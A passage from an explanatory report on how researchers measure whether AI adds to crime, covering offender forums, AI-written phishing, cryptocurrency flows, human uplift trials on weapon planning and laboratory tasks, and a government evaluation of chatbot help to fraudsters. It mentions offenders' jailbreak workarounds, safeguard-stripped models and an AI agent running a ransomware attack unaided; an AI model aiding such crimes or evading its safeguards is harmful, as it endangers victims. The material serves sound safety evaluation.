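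The companies must also agree on a period and on what counts as misuse. If one bans mainly fraudsters and another mainly hackers, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will give a huge estimate of the unseen population. Tips between companies lower the estimate, because each ban that follows a tip adds to the overlap. Companies have good reason to warn each other about dangerous users, but they could record the source of each ban and leave out those that began with a tip. This would not remove every connection between the lists.

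Fraud is the most promising subject because it has enough offenders for the lists to overlap. So few people plan mass-casualty attacks that the overlap would usually be zero, and the two-list formula, which divides by the overlap, would then give no estimate.

### From the number of misusers to uplift

Even a perfect count of AI misusers would not measure misuse uplift. In the invented country, an investigator could at best use AI companies' records to identify the 600 grandparent fraudsters who use AI, not to show that AI raised the total from 1,000 to 1,100. To find that increase, the investigator would have to estimate how many fraudsters there were before and after AI arrived, whether or not they used it. That requires lists from police or banks, because AI companies have no records from before their products existed.

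To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 fraudsters, such a comparison would need a standard error of no more than about 25 for each estimate. If each estimate came from two independent lists of equal length, each list would have to include more than half of all fraudsters. The result would still describe only one of the four links between a tool and a loss.

As with crime reports, a constant bias would not distort the percentage change. But AI may also change how easily fraudsters are detected. Two independent lists would still give the right total if AI helped all fraudsters equally to stay off the police list. If it helped only the careful ones, the bias would change at the same time as the number of fraudsters, and the investigator could not separate the two changes.

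## Reading the traces offenders leave online

Cybercriminals and fraudsters advertise tools, ask each other for advice, send emails, write malicious software (malware) and collect payments. Much of this leaves records that investigators can study without questioning anyone or relying on victims to notice the crime. Each kind of record gives evidence about a different step between a tool and a victim's loss.

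| Trace | What it can reveal | Link it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Forum and chat posts | Which tools offenders try, praise or give up | Number of offenders, through the skill a newcomer needs |
| Prices in illegal markets | What tools and services cost | Number of offenders and attempts per offender |
| Malicious emails | How offenders write, and how much they send | Attempts per offender |
| Malware samples | How attackers build their software | Attempts per offender and chance of success |
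| Cryptocurrency flows | What victims pay | All four links together, as total loss |

### What offenders tell each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts made on cybercrime forums and chat channels over 15 years. Keywords such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model" matched 808,526 discussion threads. The researchers kept the 97,895 threads that began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, the last from 10 December 2025.

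They first used software to group the threads by topic. Only 11 of the 122 topics were about AI, and none of these had more than 100 threads in any month. The software probably undercounted threads about AI, because it failed to assign a topic to 44 percent of the threads in six forum sections devoted to AI.

Two people then read 3,203 threads. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics, and a language model selected the other 2,603 by searching for discussion of "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from plain-language instructions. About four fifths of the model's selections were relevant, but they gave a misleading picture of the forums because they were mostly long debates about coding and missed other uses of AI that were far more common in the random sample.

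Keyword counts can also mislead. The security company Group-IB reports a 371 percent rise since 2019 in dark-web forum posts containing AI keywords. Such a count includes news links and complaints about chatbot spam, and it rises when a forum gets busier.

Hughes and colleagues found that offenders used AI mainly in schemes that were already automated and earned little per attempt. They filled websites with AI-written text to collect advertising money, ran social media bots and kept up more conversations in romance scams. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code, but novices benefited little from chatbots and kept using ready-made scripts. Chatbots sold for crime, such as WormGPT, attracted much excitement, but hardly anyone described using them successfully. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT.

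The researchers conclude that by the end of 2025 AI had not widely disrupted cybercrime or made it much easier for beginners to get into. One reason is that beginners could already buy or copy most of the code they needed. Safeguards also seem to have helped. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around mainstream models' restrictions rarely worked for more than a week.

Much of this conclusion rests on what forum members did not discuss. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI tools that manage networks of hijacked computers or cash out stolen money, and they argue that sellers would have advertised such tools if they worked. This argument is plausible for tools that someone wants to sell, but a gang with a profitable method has good reason to keep it quiet. Discussion can also fade because a method works. Talk of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which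 the researchers interpret as a sign of successful adoption.

The forums were also open to anyone, so they reveal little about organised groups. Members discussed voice and video fraud against companies mostly as something they had read about in the news. Someone studying grandparent fraud therefore could not conclude from these forums that voice cloning is rare.

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, partly fill this gap. They searched for discussions of malicious AI use from January to July 2025, using a tool from Flare Systems, the security company where Paquette works. The search returned 12,707 threads. They kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 21 forums. About 45 percent of these threads came from XSS and Exploit.in, two elite forums that vet their members or admit them by invitation. Participants showed advanced technical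 skill in nearly a third of the threads.

Even these offenders were mostly still experimenting with AI in early 2025, a stage that Dupont and colleagues call "experimental curiosity." They discussed 27 AI products made for crime, but 21 came up only once or twice, and members dismissed several as scams. They saw more promise in using AI for fraud than for malware, with ideas such as an assistant that suggests persuasive arguments to a scam caller in real time.

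Because the two studies agree, it is less likely that Hughes and colleagues found little disruption only because they looked at low-level forums. But skilled offenders may keep their best methods to themselves, and some participants were probably undercover security analysts. Dupont and colleagues also excluded threads about AI-made sexual images, so their study cannot show how far offenders had adopted AI for that purpose.

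Both studies predate the AI models of 2026. In June of that year, *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026*, by the security company Rapid7, still described AI mainly as a way to speed up routine tasks. In August, Lyne and MacColl wrote in *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that AI was "not (yet) fundamentally reinventing cybercrime".

There are also signs of change. *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), from the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, describes a July 2026 case in which an AI agent carried out the technical steps of a ransomware attack without human direction. Ransomware locks files until the victim pays, but this victim had no reliable way to pay.

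Two reports from November 2026 conflict on how well criminals use AI. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study that found criminals running attack campaigns with autonomous agents. Four days later, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reported a Proofpoint researcher's view that AI had led attackers to make many mistakes and that there was little evidence of greater sophistication. Both accounts can be true if a few groups use agents well and many others use AI badly. Forum data from 2025 cannot show how common each kind of use is now.

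### How much malicious email AI writes

Emails are evidence of what offenders did, not only of what they discussed. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the email security company Barracuda to analyze hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI wrote 51 percent of spam and 14 percent of the emails in business email compromise by the end of that period.

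Nobody can be sure who or what wrote a particular email, so the researchers relied on software that detects AI-written text. They assumed that people had written all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release, and used these to measure the detectors' false positive rate. They also generated emails with AI to measure how many the detectors caught.

Two rates describe a detector's errors. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written messages that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-written messages that it correctly leaves unflagged. The flagged messages are a mixture of correct detections and false positives:

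flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent (these and the following detector figures are invented). If it flags 14 percent of messages, the true share is (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 12 percent. If it flags 6 percent, the true share is only about 1 percent, because most of the flagged messages are false positives.

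When AI use is rare, the estimate of its share depends heavily on the detector's exact specificity. If researchers measured specificity on only 400 human-written emails and the detector wrongly flagged 20, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 92 to 97 percent. A flagged share of 6 percent would then be consistent with a true share anywhere from zero to about 4 percent.

Both error rates can also change over time. Researchers can no longer be certain that a recent email was written by a human, so they have to keep using the specificity measured on old emails. Suppose people start to write more like chatbots and specificity falls from 95 to 92 percent. If the true share stays at 1 percent, the detector will flag 8.7 percent of messages, and the formula with the old specificity will give an estimated share of 5 percent, so AI use will appear to have grown fivefold.

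Better models cause the opposite error. If sensitivity falls from 80 to 50 percent, a true share of 40 percent will appear to be 24 percent. The security company Sublime Security quotes a warning that reliable detection may become impossible as AI text becomes more like human writing. Researchers can remeasure sensitivity with each new model, but they do not know which models and instructions offenders use.

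The steady rise after ChatGPT's release, and the large gap between spam and business email fraud, are still good evidence of when and where offenders adopted AI. The exact percentages are less certain because they cover only emails that Barracuda had identified as unwanted or malicious, which excludes any polished message that escaped detection.

The percentages also do not measure whether offenders sent more email. Suppose they used to send a million spam messages a month and AI now writes 51 percent of their spam. They may still send a million, with AI writing 510,000 that people would once have written. Or people may still write a million while AI adds another 1.04 million, roughly doubling the number of attempts.

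The emails' content gives some evidence of how likely they were to succeed. AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer errors, but they did not convey more urgency, a common way to pressure victims. The study's lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their writing rather than change their strategy. Better writing may persuade more people, but the emails alone do not show whether anyone paid. Some AI-written messages were reworded versions of the same email, apparently to test which wording got past filters and drew more clicks.

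Rewording can also distort the count. If one gang sends 1,000 copies of an email written by a person and another sends 1,000 AI rewordings of a single email, an analyst who removes exact duplicates will count one human-written email and 1,000 AI-written ones.

### Malware samples and market prices

Malware counts can also mislead. Analysts usually identify a file by its hash, and attackers can use AI to produce many files that work identically but have different hashes, as Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* explains. A tenfold increase in samples may therefore involve no new capability and no additional victims. Grouping files by what they do gives a better count, and decoy computers can record how often attackers use the malware.

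It is also difficult to tell whether AI wrote a piece of malware. In a 2025 phishing case described by Sublime Security, Microsoft used its own AI tool to analyse the malicious code. The tool flagged overly descriptive names and an over-engineered structure as signs of AI authorship. Such signs may be convincing in a single case, but estimating the share of malware that AI wrote would require knowing their sensitivity and specificity. Programmers can remove the signs, or copy AI-written code from a legitimate project.

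Prices can show whether a tool is becoming easier to obtain. TRM Labs reports prices of \$400 to \$1,200 for ransomware kits that require no coding, and about \$3,000 for a one-year package for faking video identity checks. In 2023, a forum member studied by Hughes and colleagues offered to turn photographs of women into fake nudes for \$1 each. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see how well safeguards work. If a mainstream model began to produce these images freely, few people would still pay a specialist, and the price should fall.

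However, a price can also fall because buyers find the product useless. Investigators who also know how many people buy can often tell whether this is the cause, because sales tend to rise when supply gets cheaper and fall when buyers are disappointed. Advertised prices alone are weak evidence, particularly in a market with as many scams as Dupont and colleagues found.

Repeat purchases are more informative. If, hypothetically, 600 fraudsters running grandparent scams each renewed a voice-cloning subscription at \$1,000 a year, they would presumably expect it to be worth at least \$600,000 a year to them in total. But the benefit could come from saving time or taking victims from rival fraudsters, so it need not equal the added harm.

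### Following cryptocurrency payments

Many cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, the blockchain. Analysts can add up the payments that reach addresses they have linked to scams or ransomware gangs. These totals come closer to measuring financial harm than forum posts or emails do, but they miss victims who pay by bank transfer or gift card.

Totals for illicit crypto payments depend on how many criminal addresses analysts have identified. *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* puts payments to illicit entities in 2025 at \$158 billion, the highest figure yet. TRM Labs attributes the rise partly to new sanctions, which made more payments count as illicit, and partly to better identification of addresses. The company has also changed its method because it believed its earlier totals were too low. Investigators measuring a trend should therefore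 apply the same method and legal definitions to every year.

The blockchain also does not record whether an offender used AI. Analysts can sometimes see a scammer's address paying a seller of AI tools, but scammers who buy such tools may already have been more successful than those who do not. Payments are still worth tracking. TRM Labs reports that the number of ransomware variants rose sharply in 2025 while total ransom payments stayed flat or fell, so a count of variants alone would have suggested a growing threat. Flat payments do not rule out misuse uplift, because they might have been lower without AI.

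### An adoption score of 54 out of 100

Some companies combine such traces into a single score. TRM Labs puts AI adoption in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100 in 2026, up from 28 in 2024. It scores four types of crime on three components:

- prevalence, the share of known activity that involves AI
- breadth, the number of stages, from choosing targets to cashing out, at which offenders use AI
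- sophistication, from simple text generation to autonomous systems

Where the company cannot measure AI use, its experts judge the score. The company does not publish the weights of the components, and these can change the total a great deal. Suppose a type of crime scores 20 for prevalence, 80 for breadth and 70 for sophistication. The total is 57 with equal weights, 42 if prevalence counts for 60 percent and the others for 20 percent each, and 64 if prevalence counts for 20 percent and the others for 40 percent each.

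The score can also rise even if the number of offenders using AI does not. If analysts found AI at two of the five stages last year and four this year, breadth might rise from 40 to 80. With equal weights and no other change, the total would rise from 43 to 57, or about 30 percent. Readers of The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) could easily assume that 40 percent more offenders were using AI.

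TRM Labs sells investigation software to governments and banks, so it benefits if they worry about AI crime. *Testimony of Ari Redbord*, given to the US Congress in 2025 by the company's head of policy, presents TRM's three stages of criminal AI adoption. The findings may still be right, and some run against the company's commercial interest. For example, Redbord acknowledges that drug dealers have adopted little AI and that the company has seen none in the laundering of ransoms on the blockchain.

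The report's separate figures are more useful than the score because readers can examine what each one counts. Mentions of AI in scam reports grew about 25-fold from 2022, but only about 13-fold when TRM Labs left out victims who had used a chatbot just to look into a scam. Even the lower figure includes scams that used AI only as bait. Reported losses to AI scams rose 400-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but the company warns that the rise started from a very small base and was driven by one unusually large report.

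### From adoption to added harm

Traces are most useful for showing when offenders adopted AI and what they used it for. The emails suggest that spammers adopted it sooner and more widely than business email fraudsters, and the forums suggest that it was more useful for fraud than for malware. Researchers can use such findings to choose which offences and months to compare in a before-and-after study of a model's release.

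Researchers cannot infer how much harm AI added just from offenders' adoption of it. TRM Labs counted 201 cryptocurrency hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, and thinks AI contributed to the increase. The rise is too large to be chance if the hacks were independent, but it could be due to more targets or to analysts finding a larger share of the attacks. The number of hacks is also a poor guide to losses, since 4 percent of the hacks accounted for about 75 percent of the money stolen.

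Competition between offenders also makes the inference harder. When offenders compete for a limited number of victims, those who use AI may take victims from those who do not. Some romance scammers in the forums Hughes and colleagues studied complained that potential victims had grown more suspicious or now talked to chatbots instead.

In the invented country, suppose the fraudsters who use AI gain 940 victims a year, but 300 of these would otherwise have lost money to other fraudsters. The misuse uplift is then 640, but even a perfect record of the AI users' chats and payments would show a gain of 940. An investigator can find the uplift only by comparing the total number of grandparent fraud victims, with or without AI involved, with the number there would have been if no fraudster had used AI.

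## Experiments with harmless stand-ins for the crime

Researchers can give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and ask everyone to attempt a safe task that resembles part of a crime. This provides the comparison between people with and without AI that offenders' online traces lack. Success at the task is a surrogate outcome, a harmless result that researchers measure in place of the harm.

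### When a surrogate can replace the harm

Medicine has a well-known example of a misleading surrogate. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die than people with few. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress irregular beats, expecting to save lives. In the 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared such drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them were more likely to die than patients given the placebo.

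Irregular beats did predict death, but they were not a good surrogate because the drugs also affected patients in ways that counting heartbeats could not reveal. A surrogate can fully replace the real outcome only if the treatment affects the outcome entirely through the surrogate. In statistical terms, among people with the same surrogate result, the distribution of outcomes should be the same whether or not they received the treatment.

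Tests of fraud tools can easily fail this condition. Suppose researchers in the invented country play scam calls to volunteers, and a cloned voice convinces 25 percent more of them than a human impersonator does. In real calls, the banks' AI screening cancels that gain, but the test leaves out that screening. It also leaves out the extra offenders and calls.

Medical researchers can check a surrogate by collecting many trials that measured both it and the real outcome, and seeing whether treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome. Fraud investigators could similarly play volunteers scripts that police have seized from older scams, and check whether the scripts that fooled more volunteers had also earned more money per call. Nobody can do this for biological attacks that kill hundreds of people, because there have been almost none, so experts have to judge how much harm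 laboratory success would lead to.

### How an uplift trial works

AI companies often report how well a model answers exam questions. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its freely downloadable model Beam answered 48.5 percent of the questions correctly on a molecular biology test where a score of 33 percent beats the median expert. Reflection AI cautions that such a score does not show whether the model would help anyone perform better in a laboratory.

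A human uplift trial measures how much AI improves people's performance on a task. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either an AI model and the internet or the internet alone. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders who don't know who had AI score the results. The difference in scores between the groups estimates the effect of adding AI to internet access.

The choice of task largely determines what a trial can find. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) list the requirements for a good task. It must be safe even if a beginner makes mistakes. It should be so hard that few people can complete it without AI, and it should resemble something a plausible attacker would need to do. Volunteers who fail one part should still be able to attempt the next, and instruments rather than opinions should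 determine success.

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how difficult it is to measure AI's effect with a harmless task. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a common, harmless procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had succeeded, so the task was too easy to separate the groups well. Staff had also helped participants who got stuck.

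Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials should focus on describing how AI helps instead of seeking statistical significance, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. They did learn from observation that an early version of the AI kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. But a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is, and differences between people are a reason to recruit more volunteers to measure it.

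### Three trials with three kinds of ratio

Three larger or more influential trials reached quite different results, partly because they measured different things.

The first experiments tested planning. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people, hired through outside firms. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 made far fewer critical mistakes, and the model's system card (the safety report published with it) puts their average score at 2.53 times the control group's.

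*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Ten, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically completed one long coding task each, either with or without AI. Overall, the novices did much better with AI, with a reported ratio of 4.16.

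The third trial took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent) achieved.

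| Trial | What volunteers did | Reported ratio, AI to no AI | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wrote a plan | 2.53 | Average marks from graders |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions and wrote code | 4.16 | Odds of a correct answer |
| Hong and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory | 0.79 | Share who completed the core tasks |

These ratios are on different scales. A plan with 2.53 times the marks is not 2.53 times as likely to work, because a single remaining mistake could make it fail. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a ratio of accuracy. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. With the same odds ratio, a group that started at 50 percent accuracy would reach only 81 percent.

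The laboratory result is also less conclusive than it looks. With only nine completions, the 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have greatly reduced the chance of completion or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and outside forecasters expected 12 and 27 percent. At the control group's actual completion rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

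Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In one task, growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference slightly too small to be statistically significant. Using a model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, which they had chosen in advance.

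*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, interprets the last two trials as a sign that AI helps more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial supports part of this explanation, since models often gave wrong technical details and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show movements that are hard to put into words.

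Novices did better with AI in seven of the eight digital problem sets. In the eighth, the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and the AI group scored slightly lower than the control group (0.53 versus 0.58). Part of the benefit in the other sets may therefore have come from finding the right source quickly. If so, a malicious novice who already had a good manual would gain less from AI.

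### When better answers do not produce better plans

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these trials, in which Amazon tested a model before release with 527 non-experts. Each participant received a fictional attacker's life story, budget and target, and wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Experts who did not know which plans involved AI rated their accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

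The trial tested two ways of using AI. Some people had the model from the start, and the researchers compared their plans with those of people who had only the internet. Others wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. To count as material uplift, the result had to be a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale, on the same measure in both comparisons.

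Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet across the four domains, experts rated the model's instruction at least as good as an expert's in 19 percent (biological) to 69 percent (chemical) of cases. Good answers from a model are therefore weak evidence that its users will produce better plans than they could with a search engine. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test.

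Nobody revised a plan on the second day without AI, so any improvement between the two days could have come from the extra day of work rather than from AI. Requiring both comparisons to agree reduces the risk of a false alarm from this cause, but it can also hide a real effect if AI helps people write a plan from scratch and doesn't help them improve one they already have.

For Gupta and colleagues, the most basic limit of their work is that nobody carried out the plans. The experts' ratings are predictions, which may be right about which of two plans is better but wrong about whether either would work.

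### From volunteers to offenders

Trial conditions break down in practice. Control-group members may use AI secretly, and members of the AI group may ignore it. If everyone who uses AI benefits equally, then:

measured effect = true effect × (share of the AI group who use it − share of the control group who use it)

Suppose AI raises success by 12 percentage points, but only 90 percent of the AI group use it and 20 percent of the control group use it secretly. The trial would then measure a gain of only 8.4 points. Hong and colleagues blocked AI services on the volunteers' devices and network, and only four of the 76 people in the control group reported any use. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust, since they recorded all use of AI on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere.

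The control condition, web search without AI, is also becoming artificial. Ordinary search engines now show AI answers, which researchers have to block.

Reflection AI's November 2026 trial of Beam compared it with Kimi K3, a rival model that is also freely downloadable, instead of with web search. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the models, but it was small and could easily have missed a real one.

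Results also go out of date. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out six months later. By December 2026, the models it tested were well behind the best available, so the modest effect it found may understate the effect of current models. Models can also change during a trial, and volunteers in this one received a new OpenAI model on day 28. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping to one version. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the result then describes only one model, which offenders may soon stop using.

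Volunteers have different motives from offenders. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, most people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist. Someone planning an attack might work on it obsessively for years, with or without AI, and AI might matter less to such a person than to a volunteer with a few hours.

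The laboratory trial also differed from a real attack in its circumstances. Volunteers had equipment and supplies in front of them, and nobody was trying to catch them. A real attacker would have to obtain materials without attracting attention, and a chatbot might help a lot with that or not at all. Real attackers might also have trained accomplices, whereas the trial blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help.

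The average effect may also be the wrong quantity to measure for very rare crimes, since one exceptionally capable person could be enough for a catastrophic attack. Suppose AI turns failure into success for one novice in a hundred and makes no difference for the rest. A trial with 77 people in its AI group would have only a slightly better than even chance of including such a person, and one extra success would not be statistically significant.

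For biological attacks, uplift trials therefore help estimate two links of the chain: how many more people could become capable of an attempt, and how likely an attempt is to get through its technical stages. They give no information about how many capable people would want to try.

### What a trial report should disclose

Readers can judge these limits only if companies describe their trials in detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It mainly covers exam-style tests, with preliminary guidance on human trials, but most of its requirements apply to both. A report should state:

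- which version of the model the company tested, and which safeguards were active
- who the graders were and how often they agreed
- how the people in the comparison group were recruited and how well they did
- which results would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether it had written this down beforehand

The last requirement stops a company from explaining away a bad result. If a company decides only after a trial that a doubling of scores is tolerable, outsiders can't tell whether it would also have accepted a tripling.

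Some details could help an attacker, such as the exact questions or the most useful answers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. They mention Anthropic's planning trial as a case where outsiders would learn more if they could examine the method.

The *Principles and Guidelines* also set a strict standard for claims of a new effect, which should have a p-value below 0.005 rather than the usual 0.05. This means that if there were no effect, a result at least as extreme would occur less than once in 200 trials. Among people who attended nearly all sessions of the laboratory trial, AI significantly improved success at growing cells by the usual standard (p = 0.025) but not by this one. A strict limit protects against false alarms, which are likely when researchers test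 many outcomes. But it requires larger trials, and for a safety decision, missing a dangerous effect may be worse than a false alarm. Reporting the full interval lets readers weigh both kinds of error.

### What a chatbot gives a fraudster

For fraud, the UK AI Security Institute has tested the models themselves instead of people using them. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) worked with police and policy experts on three scenarios: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. They asked 14 models a fixed series of 12 questions per scenario, ranging from planning the crime to avoiding detection. Half of the series stated the criminal purpose openly, and half gave an innocent reason.

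Another AI model graded 20,088 answers on two scales from 1 to 6. The first measured whether the answer contained material a criminal could use, and 88.5 percent scored 1 or 2, meaning a refusal or generic information. The second compared the information with a basic web search, and 67.5 percent scored no better than the search. Mai and colleagues conclude that text models give fraudsters relatively little help unless the fraudsters make a serious effort to get around the safeguards.

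These percentages depend on which models and questions the researchers included. Of the 30 model settings they list, 17 are versions of Anthropic's Claude, one of which had the lowest predicted scores. A fraudster would look for the most helpful model, not an average one. For two models with their safeguards removed, 22.5 percent of answers contained material that was at least ready to use. A fraudster would also avoid mentioning a crime, and innocent wording raised the predicted scores by about one point on each scale.

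The second result can also be read as a sign that AI sometimes helps, since about a third of the answers beat a basic web search. However, experts judged what a search would probably find without anyone running one, and Mai and colleagues acknowledge that a measured comparison would be stronger. An uplift trial could provide that comparison. Volunteers would prepare a fictional scam with or without AI, and fraud investigators would grade the results without knowing who had used it.

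Even then, the trial would measure the quality of the preparation, not its effect on victims. In grandparent fraud, much of AI's advantage may come from cloned voices and automated calls, which a test of text models does not cover. The evaluation is most useful for tracking safeguards, because the institute can ask each new model the same questions and check whether its answers reveal more.

### Who would be willing

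A tool that makes a crime easier adds offenders only if more people decide to commit it. Researchers cannot ethically tempt volunteers to commit real fraud, but they can study that decision by giving them a chance to gain from a small lie.

In a common cheating game, each person rolls a die in private and receives more money for a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports should average 3.5. If some people always report a six and everyone else is honest, then:

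share who lie = (average report − 3.5) ÷ 2.5

An average of 4.0 implies that 20 percent lied. Like randomised response, this method lets researchers learn about the group without exposing anyone in it, but it measures dishonest behaviour instead of asking people to admit to it.

Köbis and colleagues used games of this kind to study delegation to AI, and reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people were more dishonest when they had an AI system do the reporting for them. This suggests that AI could add offenders whom ability trials would miss. Someone who would never lie to a grandmother on the phone might tell a program to "maximise revenue" without asking how it does so.

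Misuse uplift also depends on what the delegation to AI replaces. Criminals have always been able to hire others to make their calls, and paying someone else may ease the conscience as much as instructing a machine does. An experiment therefore needs one group that acts for itself, one that delegates to another person and one that delegates to AI. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of delegation, and the difference between the last two is the effect of AI.

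Cheating games have low stakes, cheaters take money only from a research budget, and players know they are in a study. Criminologists avoid this awareness with lost-letter experiments, in which they leave stamped, addressed letters in public places and count how many arrive. Only some letters visibly contain money, so the difference in return rates measures how much the money tempts people. In lost-wallet experiments, researchers leave or hand in wallets and see whether anyone contacts the owner. People in both kinds of experiment make a real choice without knowing that anyone is watching, but being dishonest only means taking a chance opportunity, which needs no planning or tools.

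Researchers could adapt this idea to AI by hiring people for a small job, inviting them to claim travel expenses, and giving half of them a chatbot to help with the paperwork. Any false claims would cost only the researchers. If 10 percent of people cheated without the chatbot and 13 percent with it, the study would need about 1,800 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Such a study could provide some evidence about petty fraud, but much less about people who steal life savings.

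For more serious offences, researchers describe a hypothetical situation and ask people how likely they would be to commit the crime. They can vary one detail at random, such as whether a friend or an app imitates the grandchild's voice in a story about grandparent fraud. If more people say they would go along with the app, AI may lower a moral or practical barrier. The researchers can also vary the risk of arrest or the size of the reward to see whether AI has a larger effect on people's answers.

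But people's answers to hypothetical questions have no consequences for them, and they may not know what they would do. When the question involves AI, they may also misjudge how much it would help them. Over the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, volunteers without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Someone who says they would commit fraud with AI may be expecting a far better tool than they would get.

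It would help to know whether people who cheat in games or admit to criminal intentions also break the law more often. Researchers can check this by comparing people with and without fraud convictions.

Even a clear difference between the two groups would not prove that the game is a good surrogate. Irregular heartbeats also distinguished people at high risk from those at low risk, yet suppressing them did not save lives. An investigator needs to know whether something that increases cheating in the game also increases crime. One test would be whether a measure that has already reduced real fraud, such as a warning or a visible identity check, reduces cheating in the game by a similar proportion. Until someone has shown this for several measures, these experiments can indicate whether AI makes people more willing to offend, but not how many offenders it adds.

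### Victims who agree to be fooled

Volunteers can also take the part of the victim. In a phishing study, people agree to receive deceptive emails at some point over the next few months, without knowing when or what they will look like. Researchers randomly send them messages written by AI or by experienced humans. Anyone who clicks the link reaches a harmless page, and the researchers explain everything afterwards. Unlike the grandparents in the forbidden trial, these people have consented and lose nothing if they are fooled.

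Mai and colleagues cite a recent study by Heiding and Lermen, who used six AI models to write phishing emails and found that the emails deceived 11 percent of their older volunteers. Estimating uplift also requires the rate for emails written without AI. If that rate were 8 percent, a study would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Such studies give direct evidence on the chance of success, but only for one step of the crime. Many people who click would stop before sending money, and a bank might block the payment. Volunteers who expect a trick may be unusually careful, or unusually careless because they know it is safe. If this affects the recipients of AI and human emails equally, the ratio of the two click rates may still be about right even when both rates are wrong. Researchers also have to make sure that test emails reach the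 inbox, so these studies can't measure how much better AI is at getting past spam filters, even if that is its main advantage.

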